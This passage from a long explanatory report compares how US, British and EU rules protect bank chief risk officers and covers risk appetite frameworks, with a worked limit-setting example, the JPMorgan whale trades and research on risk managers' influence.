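Both sides also cited Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. Woodstock named it as a complex bank well below $700 billion. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the OCC to withdraw the proposal and pointed out that the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in American history were all of banks in the size range it would exempt. The other two banks were Signature Bank and First Republic. All three had state charters, so the OCC did not supervise them and the heightened standards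 did not apply. Their failures are good evidence that a bank of $100 billion to $250 billion can endanger others, but they do not show whether the standards work.

Flagstar Bank's chief risk officer and head of audit wrote in favour of the change. According to Banking Dive, they argued that the standards distract examiners from the real risks, add costly layers of procedure and grow more demanding with every examination. Their view deserves some weight because the standards exist partly to protect people in their positions. But executives rarely contradict their employer in a public letter, and Flagstar had recently been in trouble itself. In March 2024, its parent at the time, New York Community Bancorp, needed about $1 billion from investors after disclosing serious weaknesses in how it reviewed its loans.

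Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the proposal "arbitrary and capricious" because the OCC had offered no evidence for the new figure. Courts use the same words when striking down agency decisions for lack of reasons, so the group may have been warning of a lawsuit.

### Protections left for exempted banks

Patrick Haggerty, a partner at the advisory firm Klaros Group, told Banking Dive that even banks outside the OCC's standards had adopted the three lines of defense and closer board oversight of risk, and that he did not expect these practices to disappear. He is probably right about the broad structure. A board that already votes on the CRO's dismissal can keep doing so, and its own rule would restrain a chief executive as effectively as the OCC's does. But the OCC would lose the power to require a vote at a bank whose board never wanted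 one.

The rules for exempted banks would still depend on the parent's size. If the parent has at least $100 billion of assets, Regulation YY would require a CRO who reports to both the risk committee and the chief executive, but it would not protect the CRO from removal. A parent with between $50 billion and $100 billion would need a risk committee, but neither Regulation YY nor the heightened standards would require a CRO.

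The OCC had not adopted the change by early September 2026, so the $50 billion threshold still stood. Its list of the year's final rules at that time did not include the change, but did include the April repeal of a related set of guidelines on how large banks should plan their recovery from severe losses.

### The gap at state banks

Fewer of these rules applied to Signature and First Republic than to Silicon Valley Bank. Neither had a holding company, so Regulation YY did not apply, and the OCC's standards did not cover them because they were state banks. The FDIC supervised both. In October 2023, it proposed guidelines under section 39 for state banks with at least $10 billion of assets under its supervision. The proposal called for a majority of independent directors, a board risk committee, and an independent risk unit under a CRO.

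The Bank Policy Institute and the American Association of Bank Directors wrote to oppose the FDIC's proposal. The FDIC withdrew it in March 2025, nine months before the OCC moved to narrow its own standards. An FDIC-supervised state bank of Signature's size can therefore still avoid both sets of requirements if it has no holding company.

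## Protection from dismissal and personal liability in Britain and the EU

Banks in Britain and the European Union may not dismiss a CRO without their directors' consent. In the United States, only large national banks have to give CROs this protection. Britain has also made CROs personally liable. Regulators vet them before they start work, and can fine them if the bank breaks a rule in their area and they did too little to prevent it.

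### The Walker Review

In February 2009 the Prime Minister asked David Walker, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley's international business, to examine how British banks were governed. Walker received more than 180 written submissions and published his final recommendations on 26 November. Banks in the same markets and under the same regulator had fared very differently, and he reasoned that only the way they were run could fully explain this, though luck is another possible explanation. He concluded that boards needed to pay far more attention to risk.

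In recommendation 24, he called for a CRO who takes part in risk decisions at the highest level and across the whole company, and who is totally independent of its business units. The CRO should report to the board risk committee and be able to go directly to its chair. Removing the CRO should require the board's prior agreement, a protection that many companies already gave the company secretary, who advises directors on procedure. The chairman of the board or of its remuneration committee should approve the CRO's pay, so that it matches the importance of the job.

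Walker also allowed the CRO to report internally to either the chief executive or the chief financial officer. The FSB was less comfortable with CROs reporting to the chief financial officer, which it found at some banks in 2013.

In the discussion accompanying his recommendation, Walker wrote that the CRO should be able to veto a new product or transaction that did not fit the board's risk tolerance. He also wanted the CRO to have the decisive say on the risks in the bank's funding, which the treasurer manages from day to day. The numbered recommendation included neither power. If the CRO disagreed with the chief executive, the remedy was to go to the chair of the risk committee.

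Walker wanted that committee to be separate from the audit committee, which was already busy with the accounts. Most of its members should be non-executive directors and the CRO should always attend, but he saw some merit in leaving out the chief executive, who could dominate the discussion. Before a large acquisition, the committee should make sure somebody had examined the risks, with outside advice where appropriate. Lehman's directors had no chance to do this before the Archstone deal. The committee should also publish an annual report on the bank's main risks and its stress tests.

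Paul Moore, the former HBOS risk manager, thought this too weak. He and Peter Hamilton proposed that risk, compliance and internal audit should stop reporting to executives. A new non-executive director would oversee these functions and meet the FSA with their heads at least four times a year. They argued that telling powerful people the truth carries personal risks, especially when everyone else agrees with one another. Walker replied that such suggestions seemed to come from very specific circumstances. He said a CRO whom the executives ignored should go to the chair of the risk committee or of the board, and approach the FSA alone only if the chair was inattentive too.

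Walker's reply works if the chair is willing to listen, but helps much less if the directors have heard the warning and want the profits anyway. In that case, Moore's regular meetings with the regulator would at least have made an outsider aware of the disagreement.

For most of his proposals, Walker preferred "comply or explain", under which a company may depart from a code if it gives reasons. The FSA later wrote guidance on CROs for major banks and insurers. In 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) replaced the FSA. The PRA took over the prudential supervision of banks, and the FCA took over the regulation of their conduct. Protection from removal became a binding rule in 2014, when Britain, then a member of the EU, implemented a European directive.

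### Article 76(5) of the Capital Requirements Directive

Under Article 76(5) of the 2013 directive, a bank's risk function must be independent of its operations and have enough authority, stature, resources and access to the board. It must help shape the bank's risk strategy and take part in all material decisions about risk. Its head must be an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for risk. A bank too small or simple to justify a separate post may give the job to another senior person who has no conflict of interest.

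Under the directive, a bank may not remove the head of risk without prior approval from the "management body in its supervisory function", meaning the people who oversee the executives. In Germany this is the supervisory board, which has no executives, and on a single British-style board it is the non-executive directors. This wording is stricter than Walker's, which calls for a vote of the full board, including the chief executive and any other executives on it.

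The head of risk must also have direct access to the same people where necessary and be able to warn them independently of senior management. Article 92 requires the remuneration committee to directly oversee the pay of senior risk officers. The directive has no asset threshold like the OCC's $50 billion, so a European bank of Signature's size would have had to meet all these requirements.

Walker's veto is optional in the EU. The European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes detailed guidance for bank supervisors, expects the head of risk to be able to challenge management's decisions and the bank to record the grounds for any objection. A bank may also give the head of risk a veto over decisions made below board level if it defines the veto's scope and how it can be appealed. The record of objections may be more useful than the veto because examiners can review it.

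In 2024 the EU amended the directive and gave member states until January 2026 to adopt the changes. The amendment extended protection from removal to the heads of compliance and internal audit, and called for supervisors to assess the suitability of all these officers at certain large banks. It also required banks to draw up individual statements of the duties of their executive directors, senior managers and heads of control functions. Britain, which had left the EU by then, had used a similar document since 2016.

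### The Senior Managers Regime

Protecting risk officers from dismissal did not address what concerned British politicians more, that hardly anyone had been punished for the crisis. The FSA fined only one HBOS executive, Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending and paid £500,000 in 2012. That summer, after Barclays admitted trying to manipulate a benchmark interest rate, Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wanted regulators to know in advance which person was responsible for each important part of a bank.

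Parliament legislated that year, and the Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016. A person needs a regulator's approval before taking one of the listed "senior management functions", which include the CRO's, called Chief Risk or SMF4. The bank first satisfies itself that its candidate is fit and proper, then applies to the PRA, which decides with the FCA's consent. A chief executive therefore can't appoint a compliant CRO without the regulators' approval, though they could still approve such a candidate.

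Under the PRA's current policy, *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), every bank must have an approved chief executive, finance chief and board chair, and an approved CRO where proportionate. Banks with £250 million of assets or less need few senior managers beyond the first three. Two people may share a function if the bank can justify it, but each is then accountable for all of it.

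With each application, the bank submits a statement of responsibilities setting out what the candidate will answer for. Regulators use it if something later goes wrong. Under the "duty of responsibility", they can act against a senior manager if they show that the bank broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on managers but reversed this in 2016, before regulators had punished anyone under the original version.

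The regime also requires banks to make a named senior manager responsible for safeguarding the independence of the risk function. This is normally a non-executive, such as the chair of the risk committee. If the chief executive forces out a CRO for objecting to a deal and that director does nothing, the director may personally have to explain this to the PRA.

### How liability could help or hurt a risk officer

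If a bank's stress tests leave out its commercial property loans, as Lehman's did, the PRA may decide that the bank has broken the PRA's requirement for effective risk management. If stress testing is in the CRO's statement of responsibilities and the CRO never raised the omission, the CRO risks a personal penalty. But if the CRO asked in writing for the money to fix it and the chief executive refused, the CRO has a good defence, and the written request is evidence that the chief executive knew about the omission.

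Ignoring a warning from the CRO therefore becomes riskier for the chief executive and the heads of large businesses, who have their own statements of responsibilities and duties. Liability also gives the CRO a good reason to object, as the OCC's duty to report does, because going along could end the CRO's career. Senior managers must also tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told. Britain's earlier regime for approved staff included a similar duty. This duty is hard to reconcile with Walker's view that a CRO should rarely approach the regulator alone.

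The same incentives could make a CRO defensive. An officer who fears an investigation has reason to spend time documenting their diligence and to refer every doubtful matter to the risk committee, where serious warnings may get lost among trivial ones. The CRO could also start opposing any unfamiliar business, because regulators punish breaches but nobody punishes a CRO for a good loan the bank never made. Some bias towards caution might be welcome in a bank where everyone else earns a bonus for growth, but it becomes a problem if colleagues learn to discount the CRO's objections.

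Liability may also shrink the pool of candidates. Several firms told the government that the British regime deters recruits from abroad, particularly Americans. But firms have an interest in saying so, and they also complained about slow approvals and rules on deferred bonuses, so it is hard to know how much of the reluctance comes from liability.

A larger limitation is that the duty of responsibility applies to breaches of rules, whereas most bank losses come from lawful decisions. A board can knowingly approve a large and foolish expansion into office lending, with full records and a proper vote, and leave regulators few grounds to charge anyone. The CRO who went along with it might face no legal danger.

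### Who has been fined

The best-known penalties are few and fairly small. In 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about someone he had recruited. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the FCA's ban on Staley, with a fine of about £1.1 million, for misleading the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.

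None of these cases involved a CRO, and none was about a bank taking too much financial risk. The United States has no equivalent regime, but a regulator there has sanctioned a former CRO. Michael Loughlin, the former CRO of Wells Fargo, agreed in 2020 to pay the OCC $1.25 million over the bank's sales practices.

The threat of a fine can change behaviour even when regulators impose few fines. Most firms in a 2020 PRA evaluation said that the regime had improved conduct, though they were answering their own regulator. Still, there is no prominent British case of a CRO being punished for staying quiet about risks.

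### Covering a vacant post

The approval requirement makes it hard to quickly replace a CRO who leaves suddenly. The "12-week rule" lets a bank use an unapproved stand-in if the absence is temporary or reasonably unforeseen. Until April 2026, a stand-in could serve for no more than 12 weeks in any 12 months, and the bank had to choose a candidate, apply and receive the regulator's decision within that time.

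According to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the median decision on a senior manager took 62 days in the winter of 2024–25. A bank therefore had to apply within about three weeks of losing its CRO to have an even chance of a decision in time. By the following winter, the median had fallen to 28 days.

Since 24 April 2026, the bank has only had to submit a complete application within the 12 weeks. The regulators then have up to three months to decide, and the stand-in can carry on while they do. Many respondents had asked for 24 to 26 weeks, which the PRA refused because it did not want long cover to become normal or to weaken succession planning. But cover can now last about 25 weeks (12 weeks plus three months), so banks got almost the length they had asked for. They also have more time to find a candidate, because the regulators' decision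 no longer has to fit within the 12 weeks. If the regulators decided at last winter's median speed, a bank that applied on the final day would have an approved CRO after about 16 weeks.

The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) brought in parallel changes, most of them on the same day.

Stand-ins now have to follow the conduct rules for senior managers, and banks must report any breach. Some respondents thought it unfair to hold a temporary appointee to a permanent officer's standard. The PRA answered that it already considers how long a person has been in the job when judging whether they took reasonable steps. The rules do not give a stand-in much authority, however, and one who hopes to get the job permanently has a reason not to annoy the chief executive.

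The PRA also published examples of when banks may use the rule, and added one for people who leave because of poor performance or who go on paid leave before joining a competitor. A chief executive who wants to replace an awkward CRO is quite likely to cite poor performance. The board's consent is then the main safeguard, because the vacancy puts less pressure on the bank than before.

Under another clarification, a bank writing a reference for a departing manager should consider whether to mention a misconduct investigation that was unfinished when the manager left. This stops managers from resigning to escape a finding. It could also help a bank that wants a CRO to leave quietly, although the bank needs reasonable grounds to believe the misconduct happened.

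The 12-week rule limits how long someone can cover the post without approval, but it does not directly force a bank to fill it. Where the PRA requires a CRO, though, someone has to do the job, and that person needs approval to continue beyond the permitted period. Silicon Valley Bank went eight months without a CRO. A British bank in that position would have had to submit a candidate to its regulator well before the eight months were over.

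### The second phase of the British reform

The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out deeper changes intended to halve the regime's burden on firms. For some senior posts, a bank would assess the candidate itself and only notify the regulators. People appointed this way would have the same duties and liabilities as those whom regulators approve in advance. Regulators could still require prior approval at a particular firm, and would have two months to decide instead of three. Banks could request time-limited approval, which would suit an interim CRO. The government would also repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities and let the regulators write their own.

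Most of the 58 respondents supported notification. A minority warned that regulators judge candidates more objectively than firms do, that a group's headquarters might press its British bank to appoint someone unsuitable, and that supervisors would learn less about turnover among senior managers. These objections apply especially to CROs, because a weak CRO may suit everyone at the bank for years, whereas colleagues will notice a weak head of marketing who loses customers.

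The regulators published their proposals on 22 October 2026. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) promised a significant fall in the number of roles facing enhanced checks. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reported that the FCA expects firms to save £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of their costs under the regime. The FCA acknowledged that it would have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, and cited senior managers' continuing liability as a safeguard. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* doubted that firms would always keep unsuitable people out.

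The FCA's safeguard is weaker than it sounds because regulators have seldom used it. Prior approval lets them act before any harm occurs and without proving a breach. If regulators keep prior approval for SMF4, the chief risk function, the second phase will change little for CROs, but if they required only notification, the board alone would choose the CRO.

The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the FCA expects to apply the new rules in the second half of that year if the legislation passes. The UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) reached the House of Commons in September and was still there in late November. Ireland is moving in the same direction. The Irish Times' *Central Bank plans 60% cut in finance roles requiring pre-vetting* (2026) reported that an outside review had found that Ireland's list of these roles was much longer than other countries' lists.

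### Five sets of rules compared

Removal protection now exists in all of the main regimes except Regulation YY. Only Britain's puts a clock on a vacancy.

| | Appointment | Removal | Pay | Access to the board | Vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel principles (guidelines) | Board or risk committee approves | Board or risk committee approves; bank announces it and discusses the reasons with its supervisor | Board or risk committee approves | Direct reporting line and private meetings | No time limit |
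| Regulation YY (US holding companies, $100 billion or more) | Company must appoint an experienced CRO; no board vote required | No board vote required | Must be consistent with objective assessment of risk | Reports directly to risk committee and chief executive | No time limit |
| OCC guidelines (US national banks, $50 billion or more) | Board or risk committee approves | Board or risk committee approves | Board or risk committee approves each year | Unrestricted access; duty to report major disagreements | No time limit; board approves succession planning |
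| Britain (binding rules) | PRA approves in advance, with FCA consent | Board approves | Remuneration committee oversees | Direct access | Unapproved cover only if bank applies within 12 weeks; regulators then have up to three months |
| EU directive (binding through national law) | Bank assesses suitability; supervisor also does so at certain large banks | Non-executive directors or supervisory board approve | Remuneration committee oversees | Direct access where necessary, independent of senior management | No time limit |

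## How a risk appetite statement becomes limits on risk-taking

A CRO who can reach the board and is hard to remove still needs an agreed standard for judging deals. Otherwise a dispute with the head of a business unit is one executive's opinion against another's. Regulators want the board to set that standard in advance, in a written risk appetite statement, which executives turn into risk limits.

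Directors need the standard too, because hedges and controls make it hard for them to see a bank's remaining risk. Some banks had set risk appetites before the crisis, but these were often too vague to hold managers to, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why bank boards should set risk appetites* (2014). Even a clear appetite does little if the board doesn't enforce it. HBOS turned out to have £9 billion of hard-to-sell assets that were essentially outside the appetite its board had approved, according to Gontarek and Bender's *Examining risk governance practices in global financial institutions* (2018).

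### The terms and the people responsible

Banks and regulators used the vocabulary of risk appetite inconsistently, so the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) defined six terms for common use. Besides the risk appetite statement and the wider framework of policies and controls it belongs to, they are:

- Risk capacity is the most risk a bank could take with its present resources before it broke a constraint, such as a regulator's minimum for capital or an obligation to depositors.
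- Risk appetite is the amount and types of risk the bank is willing to take within that capacity.
- Risk limits are numbers that divide the appetite among business lines, subsidiaries, types of risk and concentrations, such as lending to a single industry.
- The risk profile is the risk the bank is carrying on a given date.

The profile should stay within the appetite. The principles also assign the work on each document:

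| Document | Drafted by | Approved by | Monitored by | Audited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite statement | Chief executive, CRO and chief financial officer | Board | Board and CRO | Internal audit or an outside assessor |
| Risk limits | CRO, with the chief executive and chief financial officer | The same three executives | Heads of business lines, and the CRO independently | Internal audit, which also checks that managers report breaches |
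| Reports on the risk profile | CRO | No separate approval | Board | Internal audit, which also checks the methods of measurement |

At some banks, executives approved the statement and the board only "noted" it. The Financial Stability Board observed that directors who had to approve the statement tended to understand it better, and told supervisors to check the minutes for signs that boards had approved it without scrutiny.

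The OCC's heightened standards give business units a larger part in setting limits. Each unit sets its own, alone or with another unit's help, while the risk unit sets limits on concentrations. The total risk these limits allow should stay within the risk appetite statement. One commenter objected that directors were in no position to approve every limit a bank needs. The OCC replied that the board must approve the statement but is not responsible for setting specific limits.

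### From a capital ratio to a position limit

Regulators compare a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. A government bond may count for nothing and an ordinary company loan for its full value. A hypothetical bank with $16 billion of capital and $130 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 12.3%.

Suppose its regulator requires at least 9%, or $11.7 billion. Measured by capital alone, the bank's risk capacity is then a loss of $4.3 billion. The board is more cautious and wants a ratio of at least 10.5% after a severe recession. If risk-weighted assets stay at $130 billion, the bank must finish with $13.65 billion of capital, and the loss it can accept is

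$16 billion − (10.5% × $130 billion) = $2.35 billion.

Holding risk-weighted assets constant is an optimistic assumption, because borrowers weaken in a recession, which can raise the weights on their loans. If risk-weighted assets rose by 5%, the bank could afford to lose only about $1.67 billion.

The executives divide the $2.35 billion into $1.4 billion for credit losses, $0.35 billion for market losses and $0.35 billion for operational losses such as fraud and computer failures. They keep the remaining $0.25 billion in reserve.

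A trader can't easily act on an instruction to lose no more than $350 million in a hypothetical recession, so the risk unit converts it into a limit on the value of bonds the traders can hold. It estimates that the bonds would lose 7% of their value in that recession, and dividing $350 million by 7% gives a limit of $5 billion. The bank also sets a warning at 80% of the limit, or $4 billion.

The OCC recommends early warnings because they start a discussion before anyone breaks a hard limit. It also prefers limits based on stress tests to limits based on overdue loans or past losses. Those last two figures look healthy during a boom, when the risk is building up.

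If the traders want to take more risk, management can give them part of the risk appetite allocated elsewhere. The principles allow a higher limit for one business if senior management or the board approves it and the bank stays within its total. Moving $70 million from the reserve to markets would raise the traders' ceiling to $6 billion and reduce the reserve to $180 million.

### Raising a limit by changing an assumption

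If the risk unit lowers its estimate of the stressed loss from 7% to 5%, perhaps after adding some calmer years to its data, the market share stays at $0.35 billion, but the ceiling rises to $7 billion and the warning level to $5.6 billion. A $6 billion holding that would have been a serious breach the day before now requires only a discussion, even though the board has made no new decision.

If 7% was the correct figure, a full $7 billion holding would lose $490 million, which is $140 million more than market risk's share. The reserve could cover that excess. But if the bank had been equally optimistic about its loans, credit losses would also come out 40% above their share. With operational losses at their full $0.35 billion, the bank would then lose $2.8 billion and its ratio would fall to about 10.2%, below the board's floor, even if every business had kept within its limits.

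A bank can't simply forbid such revisions, since the old estimate may have been too pessimistic. It can often learn more from when a revision is made than from the math behind it.

JPMorgan Chase's experience in 2012 is the best-documented example. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) examined the bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed $350 billion of surplus deposits. Its London traders lost at least $6.2 billion on a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The office had a limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. When the office went over this limit, the bank raised it temporarily and approved a new model that produced lower estimates. The bank then used the model to take on more risk, because it had not lowered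 the limit to match.

JPMorgan's new model immediately halved the measured risk, according to The Hill's *Senate report rips JPMorgan for skirting rules, disguising losses*. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* counted 330 breaches of the office's limits in the first four months of 2012 and reported that executives as senior as Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved the changes in measurement. The bank sent the OCC reports of the breaches, but OCC officials said they had focused on parts of the bank they thought riskier. Silicon Valley Bank also changed its model assumptions after its measured risk exceeded a limit.

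The subcommittee recommended investigating any new model that substantially lowers measured risk. Boards could similarly approve the assumed loss together with the dollar amount, at least for the largest exposures, and ask to see each limit under both the old and the new assumption. This would give directors more to read, but they can easily understand a jump from $5 billion to $7 billion without knowing how the model works.

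### What happens after a breach

The same invented traders can illustrate the process in the heightened standards, which the OCC has proposed to confine to the very largest national banks. When their holding reaches $4.2 billion, they have passed the warning but broken no limit. They talk to the risk unit and decide to carry on. Some weeks later the holding is worth $5.3 billion, and a 7% loss would cost the bank $371 million, which is $21 million more than the market share. The holding could have grown this much without any purchases, because a rise in bond prices also increases its value.

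The traders' unit has to monitor its own limits and report to the risk unit at least quarterly, and more often where the risk is large or volatile. The bank must grade the severity of any breach it identifies. The OCC expects a written protocol for when and how to inform the unit's managers, the risk unit, internal audit, the board and the OCC. The protocol can vary with the type of limit. The bank might report an excess of $300 million on one portfolio only to the unit's managers, the risk unit and internal audit, but it should tell the directors at once if it forecasts that the whole bank would fall below 10.5%.

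Banks fought many parts of the 2014 guidelines, but none of the comment letters addressed this one. The flexibility may explain why.

The guidelines don't specify who may grant an exception. Each bank decides in its own protocol, and the breach provisions don't stop it from choosing the chief executive, who may want the profits from the position. The main check is then the risk unit's duty to tell the board when the chief executive lets a business break the rules. A careful bank would keep the decision away from the head of the business concerned and give every exception a maximum amount and an expiry date. It would also forbid backdating, which Lehman used in early 2008 to erase an excess from the previous month.

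The bank must record in writing how it has resolved the breach or intends to. In this case it might write that the traders will sell $300 million of bonds within ten days, or that management has moved $21 million from the reserve. Internal audit can later check whether the sale or transfer happened.

The last step concerns pay. The OCC expects consequences to reflect the size and frequency of breaches. When a bank sets pay in a business unit, it should consider how serious the problems found by risk managers and auditors were and how quickly the unit fixed them. The OCC sets no formula, so a bank could take a token amount off the bonus of a trader whose breach had earned the bank millions, and an examiner would have to argue that the amount was too small.

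### Evidence that limits change decisions

Gontarek and Bender interviewed 12 senior people, mostly risk executives and directors, at large banks and insurers with combined assets of more than $9 trillion. Seven of the 12 thought that risk appetite had begun to improve their firm's culture, and two said that staff kept to their limits better. One reported that "few crazy requests" reached the risk department any more. Another recalled about 60 breaches four or five years earlier, with five or six traders as repeat offenders. The firm cut those traders' pay, which shocked their colleagues, and breaches then fell substantially.

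Other interviewees were less sure. One said the process was taking longer than expected to have an effect, and another could find no evidence that it had one. Most of the 12 interviewees helped to run or oversee the arrangements they were judging, and the study had no comparison group. The story about the traders is the most persuasive part because it has a countable result and a plausible cause. But it comes from one firm, and the cut in pay may have mattered more than the risk appetite statement.

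For its *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report* (2019), Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, interviewed 60 directors and executives at seven large financial firms, including the country's four biggest banks, and obtained more than 29,000 documents. The firms mostly stayed within their appetite for financial risks, but several routinely exceeded their appetite for non-financial risks, such as breaking the law or mistreating customers.

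At one firm, all three financial risks stayed within appetite for the 24 months that ASIC examined. Two of its three non-financial risks were outside appetite for the whole period, and the other was close to the boundary. At another firm in September 2018, 62% of the non-financial measures were outside appetite or approaching the boundary, compared with 6% of the financial ones. One of its non-financial risks had been outside appetite for 30 months in a row. ASIC concluded that boards were tacitly accepting more risk than they had approved.

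The difference is partly practical, because a bank can sell bonds in an afternoon but may need years to repair systems that overcharge its customers. Several firms had also declared that they would comply with every law, which made a breach almost certain. But a board could get back within its appetite by stopping sales of the product involved, and only one firm told ASIC that it would change how it provided certain products if it expected a long breach.

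The good record on financial risks is weaker evidence than it looks, because a firm can stay within its limits by setting them too high to matter. To find out whether a limit restrained anyone, researchers would need to know which deals the business wanted but did not do, and neither study collected that information.

### Michael Power's objection

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, thinks the problem lies in the design as well as the execution. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), he argued that an "impoverished" idea of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis. He was criticising enterprise risk management, the practice of managing all of an organisation's risks through one framework. *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (Eight to Late, 2012), a review of Power's essay, compares this practice to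 a thermostat. The organisation chooses a setting, measures its risks and corrects any that drift too far from it.

Power doubted that a bank has a single risk appetite. Its sales staff and its auditors want different amounts of risk, and a number the board approves can hide that disagreement without settling it. He preferred to treat risk appetite as a continuing negotiation that covers values and incentives as well as measurements. In the invented bank, someone in the risk unit can move a ceiling by $2 billion with a defensible change to one percentage, even though the $2.35 billion figure looks exact.

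Power also objected to what he called the logic of the audit trail. Staff who must prove that they followed each procedure have less time to imagine what else could go wrong. Producing the proof is tiring, but it comforts them because a complete file makes them feel that they have dealt with the risk. Lehman's regulator behaved much as he would have predicted when it asked only whether the firm had reported its breach through the proper channels.

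*A futility, perversity and jeopardy critique of "risk appetite"* (Marshall and colleagues, 2018) adds that a dominant metaphor encourages people to accept its built-in reasoning without examining it.

The 2013 principles describe setting a risk appetite as a repeated process that needs continual discussion throughout the bank. They call for banks to record their reasons for taking or avoiding risks that are hard to measure, and they present the statement as a basis for directors, risk managers and auditors to challenge management. On this view, even a rough limit is useful, because a manager who wants to exceed it has to ask. One of Gontarek and Bender's interviewees said that chief executives and business heads now discussed risk appetite, which they had rarely done before. Another said that if the firm raised its appetite for property, its regulator would ask why.

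The reply is stronger for financial risks than for others. A trader's $5.3 billion holding clearly exceeds a $5 billion limit, and at Lehman a numerical limit at least left a record that investigators could use. Compliance risk is closer to what Power described. At two of the seven firms ASIC reviewed, some directors could not explain the compliance measures in their firm's risk appetite statement or understood them differently from one another. At another firm, the CRO doubted that one measure was accurate and expected to drop it, while the chair of the risk committee defended it and did not know of any plan to drop it.

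Power has since put more weight on how people use these documents. He wrote in *Artefacts of risk management* that practitioners sometimes resist and sometimes give in to the pressure to make everything auditable.

His other main criticism, which practitioners still make, was that the frameworks leave out the connections between risks. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, argued that separate statements for each type of risk leave out losses that spread from one type to another. The invented bank might lend to a property company, hold the same company's bonds and house a data centre in the company's building. If the company failed, the bank would suffer credit, market and operational losses together, even though each exposure was well within its own limit.

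GARP proposes that a bank start from a stress scenario, add up its losses across all types of risk and set one threshold for the total. Under the 2013 principles, banks should already run stress tests across the whole institution and set limits that account for how risks can compound one another. Both approaches depend on choosing the right scenario. Lehman's regular stress tests, for example, left out commercial property.

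## How risk managers gain or lose influence inside banks

Limits and stress tests restrain a bank only if the people who approve deals pay attention to them. Risk managers can shape big decisions at one bank, while few people read their reports at another with the same committees, reporting lines and models. A few researchers have spent years interviewing and observing risk staff inside banks to find out why.

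### Two British banks with equal standing on paper

*How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) is a five-year study of the risk managers at two UK-based banks. Earlier research had explained experts' influence by their place in the organisation and their personal connections. The study added toolmaking as an explanation, its term for the way risk managers adopt, use and rework tools such as reports and scenarios.

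*How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013), an article for managers, compares the risk groups at two British banks, which it calls Saxon and Anglo. The two groups had the same influence in theory, but in practice Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's was hardly visible outside its own specialisms.

Saxon's risk managers constantly looked inside and outside the bank for important problems where they could add something. They then built tools, such as a quarterly risk report, that spread their expertise. They used business managers' ideas in these tools and made sure everyone could understand the results. Anglo's group did only some of this well.

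*Do they look to you?* (2013), a blog summary of the article, gives two examples of how the tools worked. One risk group gave divisional managers early drafts of its templates for scenario planning, in which managers work through how the business would fare in different futures. The divisional managers discussed the drafts with their senior staff and suggested changes, which they could see in the final version. In the other example, a quarterly report was based on complex models, but the CRO kept it free of jargon and used the first three or four pages for a simple "traffic light" display of the bank's risks.

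Managers who helped write a template will find it harder to dismiss its results. They can also steer it away from awkward questions, which is presumably why Saxon's risk managers kept control of the design.

For one paper, researchers followed a risk manager at an unnamed British bank for about a decade. According to CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists*, she began by collecting knowledge and passing it on in person. Later she sent 10,000 booklets around the bank, presenting her department's view of risk as that of the whole organisation. She also introduced scenario planning and an early warning system, and management began using both to evaluate division heads each quarter.

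A risk manager can reach far more people with a booklet than by talking to them, but its readers no longer need to call her. Business managers can run a simple tool themselves and interpret the results to suit their plans, but they may ignore a tool that only the risk department understands. The researchers recommended that risk managers tie their tools to top management's goals and stay personally involved in interpreting the results. For example, anybody can see that office loans have an amber light, but executives may still need the CRO to explain what would turn it red.

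This account of how Saxon's group became influential is plausible, but two banks are too few to rule out other causes, such as a chief executive who liked risk managers. Influence here means that managers used the group's work. A bank could discuss its scenarios every quarter and still make bad loans, and the comparison of Saxon with Anglo did not measure whether the more influential group prevented losses.

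### Banks that trust their models

Mikes had already found that risk departments differed widely in how much they trusted their own numbers. She introduced this idea in *Risk Management and Calculative Cultures* (2009) and developed it in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (2011). Between 2001 and 2005 she did 75 interviews at two large banks, which she called Fraser Bank and Goethebank. Goethebank gave her an office in its central risk department, where she could watch people work. From 2006 to 2010 she did 53 more interviews at five other banks, labelled A to E.

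She sorted the seven banks into two groups. At Fraser and Banks A, B and C, senior risk officers thought a good model came close to showing the bank's real risk. At Goethebank and Banks D and E, senior risk officers used models to spot trends and then relied on experience and argument.

Fraser's risk officers judged their progress by how much of the bank's risk their models covered. They started with trading and lending, then added risks such as tax and computer failures. They converted all these risks into economic capital, an estimate of the capital the bank would need to absorb the losses of a very bad year. This let them compare a mortgage business with a credit card business. It also gave them influence over pay, because Fraser based bonuses mainly on growth in profit after a charge for economic capital.

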